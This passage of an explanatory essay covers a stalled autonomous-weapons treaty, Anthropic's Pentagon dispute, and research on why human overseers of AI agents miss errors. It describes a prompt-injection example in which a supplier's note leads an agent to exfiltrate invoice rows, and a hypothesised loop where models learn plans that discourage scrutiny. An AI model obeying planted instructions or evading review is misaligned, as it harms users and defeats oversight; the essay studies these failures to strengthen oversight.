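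The conference accepted neither plan. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but Jurist reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. Early on 21 November, the members instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

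States postponed deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until they have drafted it. They also still have to settle which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Thöni's government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Under the new mandate, the group is to draft the instrument itself rather than only elements of one, as before. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so a state that opposes binding limits can take part in drafting them and then block a treaty.

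### Limits in a supplier's contract

While states argue over a treaty, a company can try to limit the use of its own product. Anthropic sought assurances from the US government that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

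The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

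A contract can take effect much sooner than a treaty, and a supplier may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. But a contract covers only one supplier, and the customer can buy from another. A military might also understandably refuse a system that a company could alter or withdraw during a war, but a company that gives up that power can do little to enforce its limits on the system's use. The contract would also have to define "autonomous weapon" and settle whether an AI model that only suggests targets to a human is part of one.

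## Does requiring a human overseer keep humans in control?

Requiring human oversight keeps humans in control only if the overseer can and will correct the machine. The overseer needs enough information to recognise a mistake, the skill to judge it, the time to look, the authority to overrule the machine and a motive for doing so. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these, but designers of approval screens typically assume the overseer already has them all.

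Decades ago, psychologists began measuring how overseers fail. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch the gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it. That aid was primitive, but people supervising AI agents in 2026 experiments still caught only 14% to 76% of the mistakes.

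### What the overseer can see

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request suggests a problem.

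In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested how much reviewers need to see to refuse unsafe requests. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
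| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

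Many real prompts resemble the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

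A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve technology workers used it to check a web-browsing agent's answers. They found errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too small a gain to be meaningful in a study of this size. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. Several people who accepted wrong answers, in this study and an earlier one by the same team, said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

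### Whether the overseer knows enough

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to do six programming tasks each with help from a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

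Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an employer who assigns oversight to whoever uses the agent most may be choosing the wrong person.

Overseers with enough expertise are also becoming harder to find as the machines improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that human experts get about 65% right on a test of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model gets about 94%. Experts may still be useful as overseers, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. But an overseer who is less accurate than the machine will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

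A reviewer can correct most of a program's errors and still make the overall result worse. Suppose software gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. If a reviewer corrects three of the five errors but also overrules five of the right answers, the number of right decisions falls to 93.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, across 106 experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the average is weak evidence about current agents. However, AI is now better than people at many more tasks, and those are the tasks where the combination tended to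 fall short.

Oversight can still be useful despite these results. Most such experiments test ordinary decisions and weight them equally, whereas oversight rules are mainly meant to prevent rare, serious errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may be worth having if one of the errors they correct would have killed someone.

### Bainbridge's irony, and its return

Overseers can also lose the skill they start with, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that borrows her title, explains the argument. Designers automate the routine work because the machine does it more reliably. The operator must still step in when something goes wrong, but no longer practises the work, so "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". The operator must also act quickly, while knowing less about the current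 state of the plant because the machine has been running it.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was an unreasonable job to give people. People's visual monitoring deteriorates after about half an hour. If a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, a human can hardly tell which of the computer's decisions to reject. She also thought a job that is both boring and responsible was one of the worst kinds, because it gives people little motivation and no chance to develop the abilities it demands.

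Her remedies included better alarms, automatic shutdown where safe, and regular periods of manual control. She also suggested simulator training, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Wickens and Kessel had already provided some evidence for her view, finding that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who watched an automatic controller.

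*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". It adds that the overseer of an agent is usually also its user, who wants the work finished, and describes a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, and developers train models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce plans that discourage scrutiny.

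They propose six groups of remedies. At the clinic with the purchasing agent, these might look like this.

| Group | What the clinic could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have the manager write down what the clinic needs before she sees the agent's proposal |
| Decision design | Ask her only about orders that need her judgement, and show related orders together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant wrong orders, and watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant |
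| Training | Have her do the ordering without the agent one week in every two months |
| Workload | Limit the length of review sessions and rotate the job |
| Role design | Give approval to someone who gains nothing from approving |

Mitchell and her co-authors did not test these remedies, and they acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while someone has to authorise an agent's actions as they happen.

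The evidence does not yet settle whether people who use agents get better at catching errors or lose the skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents caught neither more nor fewer errors than other participants, but a single session with 36 people cannot show what five years of delegation would do.

### A thousand approvals a day

Lack of time is the easiest problem to calculate. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the review takes 8.3 hours, a full working day without a break. If 1% of the actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the reviewer stops six wrong actions a day and misses four.

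The 60% figure is realistic for short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

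Oversight gets much worse in long sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product, but neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions.

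Applied to 1,000 actions with ten errors among them, the three experiments give these results.

| Conditions | Review time | Errors that pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 4.5 hours | 5.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 9.2 hours | 2.4 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 2.2 hours | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | Not reported | 9.5 |

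A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each prompt reaches the fiftieth in 25 minutes, so the last row may describe most of the day. Reviewers with the organised evidence also refused 14% of safe requests, which would mean about 140 of the 990 good actions. But half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, and reviewers who expect only 1% to be wrong would probably refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe.

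An employer could hire more reviewers, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of oversight can defeat the purpose of using an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that reviewers may keep giving approval more because of fatigue and delivery pressure than because of growing trust.

### Authority without a reason to use it

Even an overseer with time and full authority may fail to remove a discriminatory system's influence on decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a 2023 test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people acted as job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained simple statistical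 models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and the "fair" ones left those two out.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some received recommendations from a fair model, some from a generic model, and some received none. They could reject any recommendation, and the researchers warned those using a generic model that relying on it might lead to discrimination.

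The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Without AI they had favoured women, but with the generic models they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The model's moderate influence was still enough to change who got the job or the loan.

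The professionals also had a reason to tolerate discrimination, because their pay depended on their chosen applicant's performance and not on fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the software. The models were far simpler than today's, so the size of the effect may differ for systems that generate fluent arguments for their recommendations, but the conflict of interest would remain with any model.

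### Who benefits from a weak overseer?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that such policies do harm because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. An employer using one of the Joint Research Centre's generic models could likewise tell a rejected applicant that a recruiter made the final decision, even though the recruiter's involvement had not prevented the discrimination.

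An overseer who catches 40% of errors is better than no overseer if the agency would use the software anyway. Green's argument applies when the promise of oversight persuades a legislature or the public to accept software they would otherwise reject. Experiments on individual overseers cannot show which situation is more common.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if the operator had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

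An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and the case shows how hard it can be to apportion blame. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed far longer on average. But the operator had been watching a video on her phone when her job was to watch the road. The NTSB blamed her inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Elish's argument can hold even when the operator is partly at fault, provided the operator's share of the blame exceeds their share of the control.

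### Reviewing only what is risky

One way to address the problem of time is to ask people about far fewer actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code produced 84% fewer permission prompts when it ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do little damage. Claude Code also used to ask for approval of each action by default, but since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have defaulted to using a classifier, software that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones.

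The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers refused 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to defeat it, the classifier still missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

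This is good evidence that software can stop more bad commands than a tired person can. It is less clear whether people then examine the remaining cases properly. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and referred only 10 of the 18 to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had to review every action. The sessions were too short for much fatigue to build up, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of asking less often. It does show that a prompt about a risky action is not enough to make people suspicious.

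A third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times out of three. All three groups reported feeling in control.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because they want to improve it, so the higher rate is not evidence that they catch more dangerous errors at that stage. For the few irreversible actions, a fixed limit like the one in the clinic's payment tool is safer than either kind of approval because it does not depend on anyone being alert at the right moment.

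### Testing the overseer

Planting errors is a good way to measure an overseer's attention, and the agent experiments described here depend on it, but an employer needs to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 120 out of 200, the interval is 53% to 67%.

There is less evidence that planted errors keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden errors participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. These samples are small,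 but if the pattern holds, an annual test would do almost nothing to keep an overseer alert for the rest of the year.

Green would go further and require an agency, before deploying the software, to justify using it, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get approval after public review. A basic test could compare the machine alone, people alone and the two together on the same cases, including some with planted errors, to show whether the overseer improves the result. Researchers have shown that such tests are possible, but there is no comparable evidence that a legal duty to run them would improve oversight.

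The test is also harder to design when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the provider and the overseer may have different ideas of fairness. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove that an oversight scheme is prone to automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests a partial solution that doesn't require agreement on which applicant deserved each job. An employer could give some recruiters a deliberately biased version of the tool, using fictional applicants, and check whether their decisions shift against a particular group.

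Any such test should also last as long as a normal shift. If reviewers tire as Anthropic's testers did, their catch rate in a short trial could be more than three times their rate after 50 prompts.
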